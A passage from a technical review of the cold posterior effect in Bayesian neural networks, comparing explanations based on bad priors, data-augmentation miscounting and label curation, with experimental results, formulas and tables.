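The results in fully connected networks fit the bad-prior view well. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, heavy-tailed priors gave lower error and better log-likelihood than the Gaussian prior at T = 1. With the heavy-tailed priors, the cold posterior effect disappeared or reversed, and warm posteriors also did worse, so the best temperature was about 1. Fortuin and colleagues infer that the Gaussian prior had made the posterior give too little probability to good solutions, such as those SGD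 finds.

Kapoor and colleagues object that there was little to explain. They put the effect under the Gaussian prior on Fashion-MNIST at about 0.25 percentage points of accuracy, and note that it was mostly absent from calibration and from the detection of unfamiliar images. But on augmented CIFAR-10, cooling raised the accuracy of Wenzel and colleagues' averaged predictions by at least four points. A change of prior that removes the small effect may not reduce the large one.

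Heavy-tailed priors also removed the effect in convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but this result is less encouraging because they did not improve standard Bayes. All the priors performed about equally well at T = 1. The effect disappeared because lowering the temperature, which improved predictions under the Gaussian priors, worsened them under the heavy-tailed ones.

Part of that harm may come from how cooling changes a Laplace prior. Its density is proportional to exp(−|w|/b), and raising this to the power 1/T replaces b with Tb. Cooling to T = 0.01 therefore makes a Laplace prior a hundred times narrower, but a Gaussian only ten times narrower. As a result, a curve of performance against temperature compares priors that tighten at different rates. The improvement at T = 1 in fully connected networks avoids this problem, so it is the better evidence.

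Correlated priors, by contrast, slightly improved predictions in the small convolutional networks and left the effect about the same size. In a ResNet-20 on augmented CIFAR-10 images, they helped more at low temperatures than at T = 1, so a better prior made the cold posterior effect larger. Fortuin and colleagues suggest that ResNets overfit at very low temperatures and that correlated priors reduce this overfitting. They draw no firm conclusion about what causes the effect in large image models, where a wrong likelihood would also fit their results. They note that an untested prior might still remove the effect. This is hard to rule out by experiment, because an experiment can test only some priors.

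Izmailov and colleagues compared three families of priors on IMDB with HMC. All three treated the weights as independent and centred them on zero:

| Prior | Accuracy | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.866 | −0.311 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 0.863 | −0.317 |
| Logistic (heavier tails) | 0.869 | −0.304 |

The logistic prior did slightly better, in line with Fortuin and colleagues' results for fully connected networks. But each figure comes from 80 samples of a single chain, which is too few to rank priors with such close results. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture affects the prior over functions more than the prior over weights does. Their data support this for priors of broadly similar shape. The three they tested were unlikely to behave differently from one another, but a prior that gave much more probability to a different set of functions still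 could.

Some researchers prefer to design the prior over functions directly, often with Gaussian processes as the model. Wilson and Izmailov consider this promising but warn that it could discard the assumptions that make neural networks useful. Another option is to learn a prior over weights from other tasks. In *Priors Matter*, Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) tried this in deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network estimates the future reward of each available action. Their agent repeatedly drew a network from the posterior and acted on its estimates for a while.

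They tested it without data augmentation on four simplified Atari games, at temperatures from 0 to 1. Agents with colder posteriors earned more reward, even in the game the team had used to tune the settings for T = 1. A Laplace prior improved the T = 1 agent. To learn a prior, the team trained ordinary agents on other environments and fitted a flexible distribution to the weights of each layer. This prior improved the T = 1 agent further and almost closed the gap between T = 1 and T = 0 in three of the four games. It barely changed the agent at T = 0, so the improvement was specific to sampling from the full posterior.

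This is some of the best evidence for the bad-prior view, because the prior was learned from different tasks and so could not contain answers taken from the test games. But a reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, so the temperature affects both what it explores and how well it predicts, and rewards reflect both. The likelihood was also wrong, because it assumed that the errors in the agent's reward estimates follow a Gaussian distribution. Van der Vaart and colleagues statistically rejected that assumption in all 19 environments they checked. When they combined the learned prior with a likelihood fitted to the actual errors of a trained agent, T = 1 did better than T = 0 in three games. In the fourth the agent learned nothing, and rewards overall were much lower than with the learned prior alone. They attribute this to the fitted likelihood's sharp peak, which makes gradient-based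 learning difficult.

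## The view that data augmentation miscounts the evidence

Most experiments that found a large cold posterior effect in image classifiers used augmented training images. The effect often shrinks or disappears without augmentation, which suggests that the likelihood is at fault. Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of the effect to augmentation and to the choice of likelihood in classification. Researchers still disagree about whether augmentation explains the effect in every architecture, and *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites work on both sides.

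The standard likelihood treats each label as a separate observation. With augmentation, the network trains on many altered versions of one photograph, all with the same label, and the modeler has to decide how many observations they count as. If that number is too low, the posterior will be too wide and cooling it will help.

### What a sampler with random views targets

Kapoor and colleagues worked out which distribution a sampler draws from when it uses augmented images. Suppose each image x has K possible views, t₁(x), …, t_K(x). At each step, SG-MCMC picks a batch of m images from the n in the training set, draws one random view of each, and estimates the slope of the log posterior. Writing ∇ for the slope with respect to the weights, the estimate is

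(n/m) Σ ∇ log p(yᵢ | tⱼ(xᵢ), θ) + ∇ log p(θ)

where the sum runs over the batch. When the steps are small, the random choices average out, so only the average of this estimate matters in the long run. Averaging over batches turns the sum into one over all n images. Each view comes up with probability 1/K, so averaging over views gives

Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/K) ∇ log p(yᵢ | tⱼ(xᵢ), θ) + ∇ log p(θ)

A factor in front of a logarithm is the same as a power inside it. The sampler at T = 1 therefore targets

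p(θ) × Πᵢ Πⱼ p(yᵢ | tⱼ(xᵢ), θ)^(1/K)

If all nK views were separate training examples, each view's likelihood would have power 1. Here it has power 1/K, which is equivalent to a warm likelihood, with temperature K, on the enlarged dataset. With K = 10, ten views of a photograph together count as one photograph. Setting T = 1/K restores power 1, so every view counts in full, but it also narrows the prior because it cools the whole posterior. Kapoor and colleagues derive the same target for variational inference.

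A Gaussian process example illustrates the loss of evidence. The augmented views lie so far from the original inputs that the model treats them as unrelated, so only 1/K of the evidence remains near the original data. The fit became more diffuse as K rose from 1 to 4 to 10. In this special case, setting T = 1/K corrects the loss exactly.

In another test, they fitted a small network to points from a spiral in one quadrant of the plane and augmented the data with mirror images, so K was 4. They sampled from the distribution above with HMC, which rules out noise from small batches as a cause. The mirror images worsened the fit to the training points, and tempering the likelihood at T = 0.1 made the fit nearly perfect. But 0.1 is colder than 1/4, and the fit was imperfect even without augmentation, so cooling did more than correct the count of the evidence. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, augmentation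 also worsened the fit to the original training images over a wide range of temperatures.

### Why counting every view in full is also wrong

Suppose that every augmentation returns the image unchanged. Counting all K copies raises the likelihood to the power K, even though the copies add no information. In this case, the 1/K weighting and T = 1 are both correct. Kapoor and colleagues point out that T = 1/K is right only if the network's predictions on the different views are completely independent.

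In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021), Nabarro, Ganev and colleagues object to full counting because the software copies one person's label for the original photograph to every view. The labels would be independent only if a different person judged each view. Full counting also fails when the number of views is unlimited. An image can be rotated by infinitely many angles within even a narrow range, and counting every rotation as an observation would make the prior irrelevant.

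In *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection*, Matymov, Tran and colleagues (2025) warn that augmentation overcounts the evidence when every copy joins the training set as a full example. Kapoor and colleagues' seemingly opposite result concerns a different procedure, in which the sampler draws one random view per step.

The right count presumably lies between one and K. Statistics has a standard formula for a simpler problem of this kind. If K measurements have equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

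K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. This is the effective sample size. For ten views with a correlation of 0.5, it is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. The sampler counts the ten views as one observation, so the temperature that would give them a weight of 1.8 is 1/1.8, or about 0.55. Independent views would give T = 0.1 and identical views T = 1. This is only an illustration, since a neural network classifier does not simply average Gaussian measurements.

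### Comparing the count with the best temperatures

The flips and crops that Wenzel and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 allow a rough check. Adding a four-pixel border to a 32-by-32 image makes it 40 by 40, so a 32-pixel crop has nine possible positions in each direction, or 81 in total. Flipping doubles this to 162 views, and 1/162 is about 0.006. The table applies the formula to ten views and to 162.

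| Correlation between views | Suggested T, 10 views | Suggested T, 162 views |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The suggested temperature equals ρ + (1 − ρ)/K, so it can't be lower than either ρ or 1/K. For T = 0.001 to be purely a correction to the count, each image would need at least a thousand views, with correlations of at most 0.001.

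Kapoor and colleagues report that the best temperature for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was 0.001. This is about a sixth of 0.006, the lowest temperature that miscounting could justify for flips and crops. If the gap is real, some of the cooling must correct a fault other than miscounting. A best temperature above 0.006 would be easier to reconcile with miscounting, because correlated views need less cooling than independent ones.

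The gap is not well established, though. Kapoor and colleagues do not state which augmentation they used for this result, so 162 may be the wrong number of views. Performance also changes little near the optimum, as these figures from *Appendix for On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* show (cross-entropy is per test image).

| T | Test accuracy | Cross-entropy |
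|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.78% | 0.534 |
| 0.1 | 91.77% | 0.359 |
| 0.01 | 92.94% | 0.352 |
| 0.001 | 93.28% | 0.348 |
| 0.0001 | 93.13% | 0.360 |

Cooling to a temperature of 0.1 gives about 80% of the total gain in accuracy and 94% of the gain in cross-entropy. The experiment did not test 0.006 because the temperatures at the cold end were powers of ten, but the nearest temperatures tested on either side gave nearly equal results.

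A more direct test in the same work measured which temperature gave the best test log-likelihood under different augmentations. With flips alone (K = 2), the best temperature was 1. The formula suggests a value between 0.5 and 1, but 1 was the only temperature tested near that range. With random crops, alone or combined with flips, the best temperatures were between 0.01 and 0.1. Kapoor and colleagues put K at about 100 for these. With AugMix, which combines many kinds of image distortion, the best temperature was 0.0001 or lower.

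Richer augmentation needed colder posteriors, as the miscounting account implies, but how cold they had to be is harder to explain. With 162 views, a best temperature between 0.01 and 0.1 corresponds to correlations between views of about 0.004 to 0.09, which seem far too low for copies of a photograph shifted by a few pixels. For AugMix, miscounting alone would require at least 10,000 almost unrelated views of every image. Either the formula is a poor guide to neural networks, or low temperatures also correct something besides the miscounting.

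### Temperature as an effective sample size

In *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022) prove that tempering can correct the count exactly in the simple case of estimating the mean of a Gaussian with known variance σ². Augmentation makes B copies of each observation and adds independent Gaussian noise of variance τ² to each copy. Copies of the same observation share its original error, so the correlation between them is ρ = σ²/(σ² + τ²).

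Bachmann and colleagues compare two posteriors. One takes the correlations into account. The other wrongly treats all the copies as independent but tempers the likelihood. The two posteriors are identical when

T* = (τ² + Bσ²) / (τ² + σ²) = 1 + (B − 1)ρ

For ten copies and τ² = σ², the correlation is 0.5 and T* is 5.5. This temperature is warm because the calculation starts by counting all ten copies in full. Kapoor and colleagues' sampler already divides the weight by the number of views, so on its scale the right temperature is 5.5/10, or 0.55, as in the earlier illustration. Whether the corrected posterior is called warm or cold therefore depends on how the sampler counts the views.

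Augmentation has not created extra data here, although the phrase "effective sample size" could suggest that it has. The effective 1.8 observations are noisy copies, each with twice the variance of the original, and all ten copies together contain 10/11 of the information in the single original observation. Cooling corrects for the sampler counting ten noisy copies as one. In image classification, augmentation does add useful knowledge, namely that a flip or a small shift leaves the label unchanged. But this is knowledge about the function, and it is not obvious that any number of extra observations can represent it.

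For regression, Bachmann and colleagues split the error of a copied label into the noise in the original label and the change in the true function between the original input and the augmented view. If the function doesn't change, every copy has the same error and the copies add no information, so T = 1 is right on the usual scale. If it changes a lot, the errors are nearly independent and the right temperature approaches 1/B. In between, no single temperature reproduces the correct likelihood in general, so tempering reduces the mistake but doesn't remove it.

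They infer that networks with more built-in invariance, meaning that their outputs change less when the input is flipped or rotated, should need less cooling. But the formula concerns the true function, and researchers choose augmentations that leave the true label unchanged. If the true class probabilities are the same for every view, the formula gives T = 1 for any network that can represent them. The prediction about architectures therefore requires that the best function a given network can learn is not perfectly invariant. That is plausible for an ordinary convolutional network, but the theorem does not establish it.

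The experiments broadly support the prediction. Bachmann and colleagues used Wenzel and colleagues' sampler to train a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 augmented with flips and crops, and found the same best temperature whether they cooled the whole posterior or only the likelihood. This counts against the idea that cooling helps mainly by narrowing the prior.

They then compared the ResNet-20 with a G-ResNet, whose group convolutions make it less sensitive to flips and quarter-turn rotations. The two networks had similar best temperatures when the data was augmented with flips and crops. Adding quarter-turns lowered the ResNet-20's best temperature substantially but barely changed the G-ResNet's. This comparison is the most informative because the same change in augmentation affected the two networks differently, as the theory implies.

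Bachmann and colleagues also tested a four-layer network with group convolutions, using only flips and quarter-turns as augmentation. The most invariant version, which does not skip positions as it scans the image, performed almost as well at the usual T = 1 as at the best temperature. When they added random rotations of 10 degrees, to which the network is not invariant, the best temperature moved clearly away from 1. The most invariant version also had the smallest differences in predicted probabilities between views.

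The near-success at T = 1 is less striking because flips and quarter-turns produce only eight distinct versions of an image. The experiment used 150 augmentations per image, but most were repeats. Even if the eight versions were completely independent, the formula would give a temperature of 1/8, so the optimum could not shift much. Group convolutions also change the prior over functions, and the G-ResNet predicted better than the ResNet-20 when each was at its best temperature. The architecture experiments therefore can't fully separate the effect of counting the evidence better from the effect of a better prior. Bachmann and colleagues accept that the cold posterior effect can also have causes unrelated to augmentation.

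### Likelihoods that count each image once

Besides its weighting, the sampler's target has the defect that its probabilities don't always add up to one over the possible labels, as a likelihood's should. Multiplying the probabilities from K views, each raised to the power 1/K, gives their geometric mean, and these means add up to less than one whenever the views disagree. Izmailov and colleagues had suggested that this defect might cause the cold posterior effect. Nabarro and colleagues tested the idea by building augmentation into the model in two ways that give valid likelihoods. One averages the predicted probabilities over the views, and the other averages the network's raw scores before applying the softmax.

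They give an example with two classes and two views of an image. The network's raw scores are (10, −10) for one view, which strongly favour class 1, and (−1, 1) for the other, which mildly favour class 2. The methods combine them very differently:

| Method | Class 1 | Class 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sampler (geometric mean) | 0.345 | 0.00004 | 0.345 |
| Average the probabilities | 0.560 | 0.440 | 1 |
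| Average the raw scores | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 1 |

Dividing the geometric means by their total gives the same result as averaging the raw scores. The total, 0.345, therefore penalizes weight settings whose predictions differ between views. Averaging the raw scores removes this penalty, while averaging the probabilities keeps a milder form of it because disagreement still lowers the probability of the correct label.

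Nabarro and colleagues tried each method in two settings. In the "finite orbit" setting, they fixed eight alterations before training and used the same eight in testing, so they could compute the likelihood exactly. In the "full orbit" setting, the model averages over every possible view. Doing this at each step would take too much computation, so they averaged over eight random views instead. The expected value of this estimate is slightly below the true log-likelihood, and the gap narrows as the number of views grows. With a single view, both methods reduce to the standard procedure.

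They sampled a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with the usual flips and four-pixel crops, and collected 300 weight settings at each temperature. The sampler ran at its intended temperatures according to the kinetic diagnostic. The cold posterior effect was minimal without augmentation and clear with standard augmentation. With the new likelihoods, it persisted in three of the four cases:

| Likelihood | Finite orbit (exact) | Full orbit (lower bound) |
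|---|---|---|
| Average probabilities | Effect persists | Effect persists |
| Average raw scores | No effect | Effect persists |

Averaging probabilities over the full orbit at T = 0.001 gave the best results overall. The case without a cold posterior effect performed much worse than the others, so Nabarro and colleagues set it aside, arguing that T = 1 should be best only in a model close to the truth.

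They also question what the experiments without augmentation show. Augmentation improves predictions, so a model that includes it is probably closer to the truth than one that doesn't. The effect may therefore disappear without augmentation only because the model is worse. They think the effect in augmented models still needs explaining, and that the cause is probably the prior or the way people selected and labelled the images.

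Kapoor and colleagues reply that a valid likelihood can still describe the data badly, since nobody labels a photograph by averaging their answers over all its possible crops. They find it implausible that the absence of the effect is a sign of a wrong model, because needing to temper is itself evidence of one. They proposed a likelihood that uses the original label once and adds terms that reward the network for giving similar predictions on every view. In their experiments, it had no significant benefit over sharpening the likelihood and was much harder to sample.

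Bachmann and colleagues object that Nabarro and colleagues treat the augmented views as hidden inputs that generated the original image, when in practice the views are made from the original. This objection applies to averaging probabilities, which is equivalent to assuming that the label belongs to one unknown view. It is less convincing against averaging raw scores, which simply makes the function more invariant.

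The results of Nabarro and colleagues refute one version of the miscounting account, which holds that the cold posterior effect is merely an artefact of probabilities that don't add up to one. Cooling still helped when they averaged probabilities over a finite orbit of augmented inputs, which gives an exact, valid likelihood.

They do not refute the claim that an augmented image deserves more weight than a single observation, because every likelihood they tested gives each image one label's worth of evidence. If that is too little, the cold posterior effect should persist, as it mostly did. Their argument about labels challenges this claim more strongly, because it is hard to see why one human judgement should count more than once.

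The results also don't refute Kapoor and colleagues' broader claim that augmentation makes the model too unsure of its training labels. Averaging probabilities still penalises disagreement between views, and so does averaging raw scores over eight random views, because the average changes from one draw to the next. Only averaging raw scores over a fixed set of views removes the penalty completely, and this was the one case without a cold posterior effect. This fits their claim, but it is weak evidence because that model predicted poorly.

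Matymov and colleagues have since returned to averaging probabilities, so that each image again counts once. Their method learns the range of the augmentations, such as the largest rotation angle, together with the network. To make training practical, they replace the logarithm of the average probability with the average of the logarithms, which brings back the 1/K weighting that Kapoor and colleagues identified. Matymov and colleagues prove that the difference between the two is small when the augmentations are mild or the network's predictions barely change between augmented versions of an image. Their method improved the calibration of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but because it trains on the averaged logarithms, this result does not show that the exact averaged likelihood would predict well at T = 1.

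## The view that the model expects too much label noise

The labels in benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 and MNIST are nearly always correct, but the standard classification likelihood has no parameter that can be set to reflect this. Several researchers think that the posterior at T = 1 therefore treats correct labels as noisy, and that data augmentation makes this problem worse. *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023) describes a misspecified likelihood as a prominent explanation of the cold posterior effect.

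In regression, the modeller chooses a noise variance, and a smaller variance makes the fitted curve pass closer to the data points. Standard classification has no equivalent setting. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-class dataset in which a few points sit among points of the other class. Someone who knows that the labels contain errors would draw a simple boundary and ignore these points, while someone who knows that the labels are correct would bend the boundary around them. A standard Bayesian neural network uses the same prior and likelihood in both situations, so it must do badly in at least one.

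A softmax network can still give a class a probability close to 1, but on this view the T = 1 posterior leaves too much weight on networks that make low-confidence predictions on the training data.

### Overestimated noise with exact inference

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, tested the idea in Gaussian process regression, where a formula gives the exact posterior at any temperature. They drew a function from the model's own prior and observed it at 100 points, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. They then made predictions with the correct prior over functions and three different assumptions about the noise:

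| Assumed noise (standard deviation) | Best temperature |
|---|---|
| 1 (too high) | Below 1 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 1 |
| 0.01 (too low) | Above 1 |

A cold posterior effect can therefore arise without a faulty sampler or a bad prior over functions.

The example explains only part of what happens in image classifiers, though. In it, as in the earlier example with one unknown number, cooling shrinks the variance but doesn't change the mean. This improves the log-likelihood but cannot make the predictions more accurate, whereas cooling raised the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 classifiers by several percentage points. Adlam and colleagues also cool the noise term when they predict, while the usual procedure draws weights from the cold posterior and then predicts with the original likelihood. With the usual procedure, the predicted variance could not fall below the assumed noise variance of 1, which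 is a hundred times the true value, so the gain from cooling would be smaller.

Their classification experiment is closer to the original finding. A neural network with random weights approaches a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide, and they used the process for a network with two hidden layers. They trained it on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, apparently without augmentation, and temperatures below 1 improved both accuracy and test log-likelihood. The classification posterior has no exact formula, so they had to sample, but they sampled the network's outputs rather than its weights.

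Adlam and colleagues illustrate the prior's assumptions about label noise by asking what would happen if a second person labelled the same image. For a clear photograph, the new label should almost always match the old one and so add very little information. In a two-class example with a very wide prior on the scores, the model gave a 2% probability that two labels of the same input would differ. At T = 0.01, this fell to about 0.4%. If labels contained no noise, every function in the posterior would have to fit every training label. Separately trained networks in an ensemble often do fit every training label, and Adlam and colleagues suggest that this is one reason ensembles outperform Bayesian neural networks on clean datasets.

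### When a dataset keeps only the images that labellers agree on

Aitchison traces the clean labels to how people build benchmarks. The students who labelled CIFAR-10 were told that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out, and the dataset's creator then checked every label. Several crowd workers had to agree on an image before it was added to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

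His simplified model of this process starts with a random image x. Each of S people labels it independently, choosing class y with probability p(y | x, θ), and anyone who finds the image ambiguous guesses. The image enters the dataset only if all S labels agree. Because the choices are independent, the probability that everyone chooses y is

p(y | x, θ)^S

This is a tempered likelihood with T = 1/S. With four labellers, if each would call a photograph a cat with probability 0.98, it enters the dataset as a cat with probability 0.98⁴, or 0.92. If each would instead say cat with probability 0.6 and dog with probability 0.4, the image enters as a cat with probability 0.13 and as a dog with probability 0.03. The other 84% of the time, the labellers disagree and the curators discard the image.

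One could object that we only see images that passed the filter, so the likelihood should be the probability of the label *given* agreement. For the ambiguous image, that is 0.13/(0.13 + 0.03), or about 0.84 with unrounded values. This conditional probability is another softmax, with all the raw scores multiplied by S, and it would not justify tempering. Aitchison replies that whether an image passes the filter depends on θ, so its presence in the dataset is evidence that the right network is confident about it, whatever the label. The likelihood must therefore cover the image's inclusion as well as its label, which restores the power S.

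The same reasoning requires a term for the discarded images, which the usual cold posterior omits. Suppose the curators continue until they have accepted a fixed number of images. The probability of each image and its label is then proportional to p(y | x, θ)^S divided by A(θ), the share of all images on which labellers following θ would agree. Dividing by A(θ) penalises networks that are confident about everything, including the discarded images. Computing A(θ) for CIFAR-10 requires knowing what those images looked like. Aitchison accepts that, for this reason among others, T = 1/S can hold only approximately.

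### Galaxies, relabelled photographs and corrupted labels

The most direct test compares a curated dataset with an uncurated one. Aitchison used Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers classified each picture of a galaxy, and reduced their answers to nine classes. For the uncurated dataset he took 12,500 galaxies at random, and for the curated one he took the 12,500 on which volunteers agreed most, keeping the balance of classes the same. He split each dataset into 2,500 training images and 10,000 test images and sampled the weights of a ResNet-18.

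Cooling helped on both datasets but far more on the curated one. As the temperature fell, the test error and the test log-likelihood each changed by a factor of about three on the curated dataset and by about 20% on the random selection. Aitchison had expected some effect on uncurated data, because he thinks sampling errors and other faults in the model can also cause one. Both datasets were augmented with random rotations, so augmentation alone cannot explain why the effect was larger on the curated data, though it could still have been necessary for an effect that large.

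Aitchison's second test used CIFAR-10H, for which about 50 people relabelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The labellers all agreed on almost half of the images. Aitchison trained on all 10,000 images and tested on the 50,000 normally used for training. The cold posterior effect was very large when he used one label per image and nearly disappeared when he used all the labels.

Fifty labels also make the likelihood about 50 times stronger, which is much the same as tempering. Aitchison thinks the likelihood should be stronger, since a Bayesian should condition on all the labels that exist. But Noci and colleagues also removed the effect without additional human labels, by taking each image's original single label, spreading a tenth of its weight evenly over the classes, and counting the result 50 times. When they drew smaller samples from the 50 human labels, ten per image were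 enough to remove the effect, but five or fewer were not.

The CIFAR-10H result therefore shows that a stronger likelihood helps, which the cold posterior effect had already shown. It provides little evidence about how many people agreed on each image. Noci and colleagues also checked the code for Aitchison's experiment and found that it used augmentation, which weakens the likelihood.

In a third test, Aitchison replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. As the noise increased, the cold posterior effect shrank and then reversed. He argues that a poor prior over weights is therefore unlikely to be the cause, because label noise should make little difference to it.

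The earlier example of a misleading prior, with θ = 2, suggests otherwise. The best temperature in that example equals the true noise variance divided by θ², so raising the variance from 1 to 4 raises the best temperature from 0.25 to 1, and raising it further pushes the best temperature above 1. Added noise can therefore remove and then reverse the cold posterior effect even when the prior caused it. The test does show that cooling works by fitting the labels more closely, which helps only if the labels are correct.

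### Curated data without a cold posterior effect

Noci and colleagues found that T = 1 was close to optimal on the full SVHN and CIFAR-10 datasets without augmentation. If curation were enough to cause the cold posterior effect, the effect should appear on any carefully labelled benchmark. SVHN's creators used crowd workers, and the CIFAR-10 labellers were told to reject any picture with two equally prominent objects. Neither dataset's documentation gives the number of labellers per image or says whether they had to agree unanimously. Noci and colleagues argue that a looser rule would weaken the effect, so there might have been too few labellers for curation to produce a noticeable effect. The curation model would then be consistent with these results, but it could not explain the large effects seen on CIFAR-10 in other runs.

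They then curated SVHN artificially. They trained a network on one part of the data and used it to label the rest. The network was overconfident, so they flattened its predicted probabilities before drawing S labels for each image from them. They kept only the images whose S labels all matched and sampled the posterior at various temperatures. The cold posterior effect appeared when they filtered both the training and test images this way, but not when they filtered only the training images.

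Aitchison's simulations had already given some evidence of this. He generated data from a Gaussian process classifier with four labellers (S = 4) and trained only on the images that all four labelled the same way. The best temperature stayed near 1 when he scored the predictions on all images, but fell to roughly 1/S when he scored them only on images where the labellers agreed.

A curated test set includes an image only if every labeller agreed on it, so the right prediction for the 60–40 image in that set is about 84% cat. A model that predicts what a single labeller would say gives 60%, and cooling moves that prediction towards 84%. In these experiments, at least some of the benefit seems to come from matching an unusually clear test set rather than from learning more from the training set. Real benchmarks filter both the training and test sets, so the mechanism could still operate there.

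Augmentation also complicates the artificial test. Noci and colleagues list it as switched on for these runs, and in a separate experiment augmentation alone produced a cold posterior effect on SVHN. So it is odd that the runs with an unfiltered test set showed no effect. The labelling network may have made those test labels noisy enough to cancel the effect.

### Counting labels with a Dirichlet distribution

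Kapoor and colleagues show how to calculate the uncertainty in the standard likelihood using a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. It has one positive number per class, which works like a count of labels already seen. The expected probability of a class is its count divided by the total. If every count is 1, all lists of probabilities are equally plausible.

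The standard likelihood adds 1 to this flat prior's count for the labelled class. With 100 classes, that class then has a probability of 2/101, or about 2%, which is the low confidence described earlier. A tempered likelihood adds 1/T instead, so T = 0.01 adds 100, as if the label had been observed 100 times.

The model can reach the same confidence without tempering if the prior counts start at a small number α instead of 1, because a single label then outweighs them. Kapoor and colleagues call this the noisy Dirichlet model, following earlier work on Gaussian processes.

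| Model, 100 classes | Count for the label | Count for each other class | Expected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard likelihood | 2 | 1 | 2/101 = 2.0% |
| Tempered likelihood, T = 0.01 | 101 | 1 | 101/200 = 50.5% |
| Noisy Dirichlet, α = 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1.01/2 = 50.5% |

The last two rows have equal averages but describe different distributions. With 200 counts in total, the tempered model's distribution for the labelled class's probability is concentrated near one half, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. With only 2 counts, the noisy Dirichlet model's distribution for that probability is almost uniform between 0 and 1. The noisy Dirichlet model favours class probabilities concentrated on at most a few classes, but leaves the reliability of the label uncertain.

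The 2% figure is only an illustration, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the real posterior may be more or less confident. T = 1 works well on the full CIFAR-10 without augmentation, so the labels of similar images evidently make up for much of the weakness there.

In their main experiment, they sampled a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.000001. Accuracy was roughly the same at every temperature and close to the best that tempering achieved. They also corrupted some labels in CIFAR-10 and in Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. At every noise level, a tuned temperature or a tuned α beat the standard model, and the best setting changed with the amount of noise. On Tiny ImageNet with many wrong labels, the noisy Dirichlet model was clearly better than tempering.

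Arbel and colleagues are more cautious in their review and conclude that modelling label noise correctly removes the cold posterior effect only partly.

### Building the confidence into the prior

Kapoor and colleagues describe the noisy Dirichlet model as the ordinary softmax likelihood with a new prior. This prior multiplies the Gaussian on the weights by a Dirichlet density for the network's predictions on each training image. It depends on the images but not their labels, and favours networks that are confident about some class. If this description fitted the experiment, the results would be strong evidence that standard Bayes needs only a better prior.

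Marek and colleagues found that a Dirichlet density with α below 1 does not give a valid posterior over a network's weights. The density grows without limit as any class probability approaches zero. This is harmless for a distribution over probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, but weights have no such bounds. Marek and colleagues took a trained ResNet-20 and varied a single bias in its output layer. The density kept rising as the bias went towards plus or minus infinity, so its integral was infinite and the posterior was improper, meaning that it was not a probability distribution. Both teams observed that a sampler run on this posterior sends the weights towards infinity.

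The proof considers the Dirichlet prior without a Gaussian prior on the bias. Adding an N(0, 1) prior would make this integral finite, but it would hardly help in practice, because with 50,000 images, ten classes and a small α, the peak would lie at a bias of around 400,000.

Kapoor and colleagues had avoided the problem by replacing the Dirichlet with a Gaussian approximation, which turns classification into a kind of regression on the network's scores. But they approximated the prior and the likelihood together. Marek and colleagues separated the two and found that the approximation contains a bounded prior and a quadratic likelihood term in place of the softmax. On augmented CIFAR-10, the two parts together matched a cold posterior, but neither did alone. The flat curve across temperatures is therefore evidence for a different model of the labels, and gives little evidence on whether a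 prior alone can replace cooling.

Marek and colleagues' DirClip prior is a Dirichlet whose log-probabilities are clipped at a fixed minimum, such as −50, so that the density stays bounded. With the ordinary likelihood at T = 1, lowering the concentration parameter α raised a ResNet-20's training accuracy on augmented CIFAR-10 from 88% to 99% and its test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, nearly as good as cooling.

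The prior pushes each prediction towards the nearest class, whether or not it is correct, and below α = 0.8 a sampler started from random weights did no better than chance. To get their result, Marek and colleagues therefore had to start the sampler from a network that already classified every training image correctly. They checked that the sampler then moved away from this starting point by comparing the spread of its predicted probabilities with that of runs from random weights.

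DirClip also rewards tiny probabilities rather than high confidence. It assigns a density hundreds of times higher to a prediction of 50%, 50% and almost exactly zero than to one of 99%, 0.5% and 0.5%. Individual networks from the DirClip posterior gave the correct class a log-probability below −10 on almost 10% of test images, which networks from the cold posterior never did. Averaging predictions across networks corrects this, but DirClip needed about 200 networks to reach a log-likelihood that the cold posterior approached with about 20.

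A second prior directly favours confident predictions. Its density is the highest predicted probability raised to the power 1/T − 1. If the labelled class has the highest probability, multiplying this prior by the ordinary likelihood gives exactly the tempered likelihood. For example, at T = 0.1 and a probability of 0.9, 0.9⁹ × 0.9 = 0.9¹⁰. Marek and colleagues prove that the product and the tempered likelihood also converge as T approaches 0.

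The tempered likelihood penalizes mistakes far more than the new prior times the ordinary likelihood does. If the network gives probability 0.9 to a wrong class and 0.1 to the labelled one, the tempered likelihood is 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth, whereas the new prior times the ordinary likelihood is about 0.04. Confident errors therefore become local peaks in the new posterior where a sampler gets stuck, and Marek and colleagues could not sample from it. They still recommend cooling in practice, and present the new prior as a theoretical justification for doing so.

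### Whether a tempered likelihood is valid

Wenzel and colleagues object to the tempered softmax because its probabilities do not add up to one, which is also true of the likelihood that augmentation produces. At T = 0.1, each probability is raised to the tenth power, so if a network gives two classes 50% each, the total is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.002. If it gives them 99% and 1%, the total is about 0.90.

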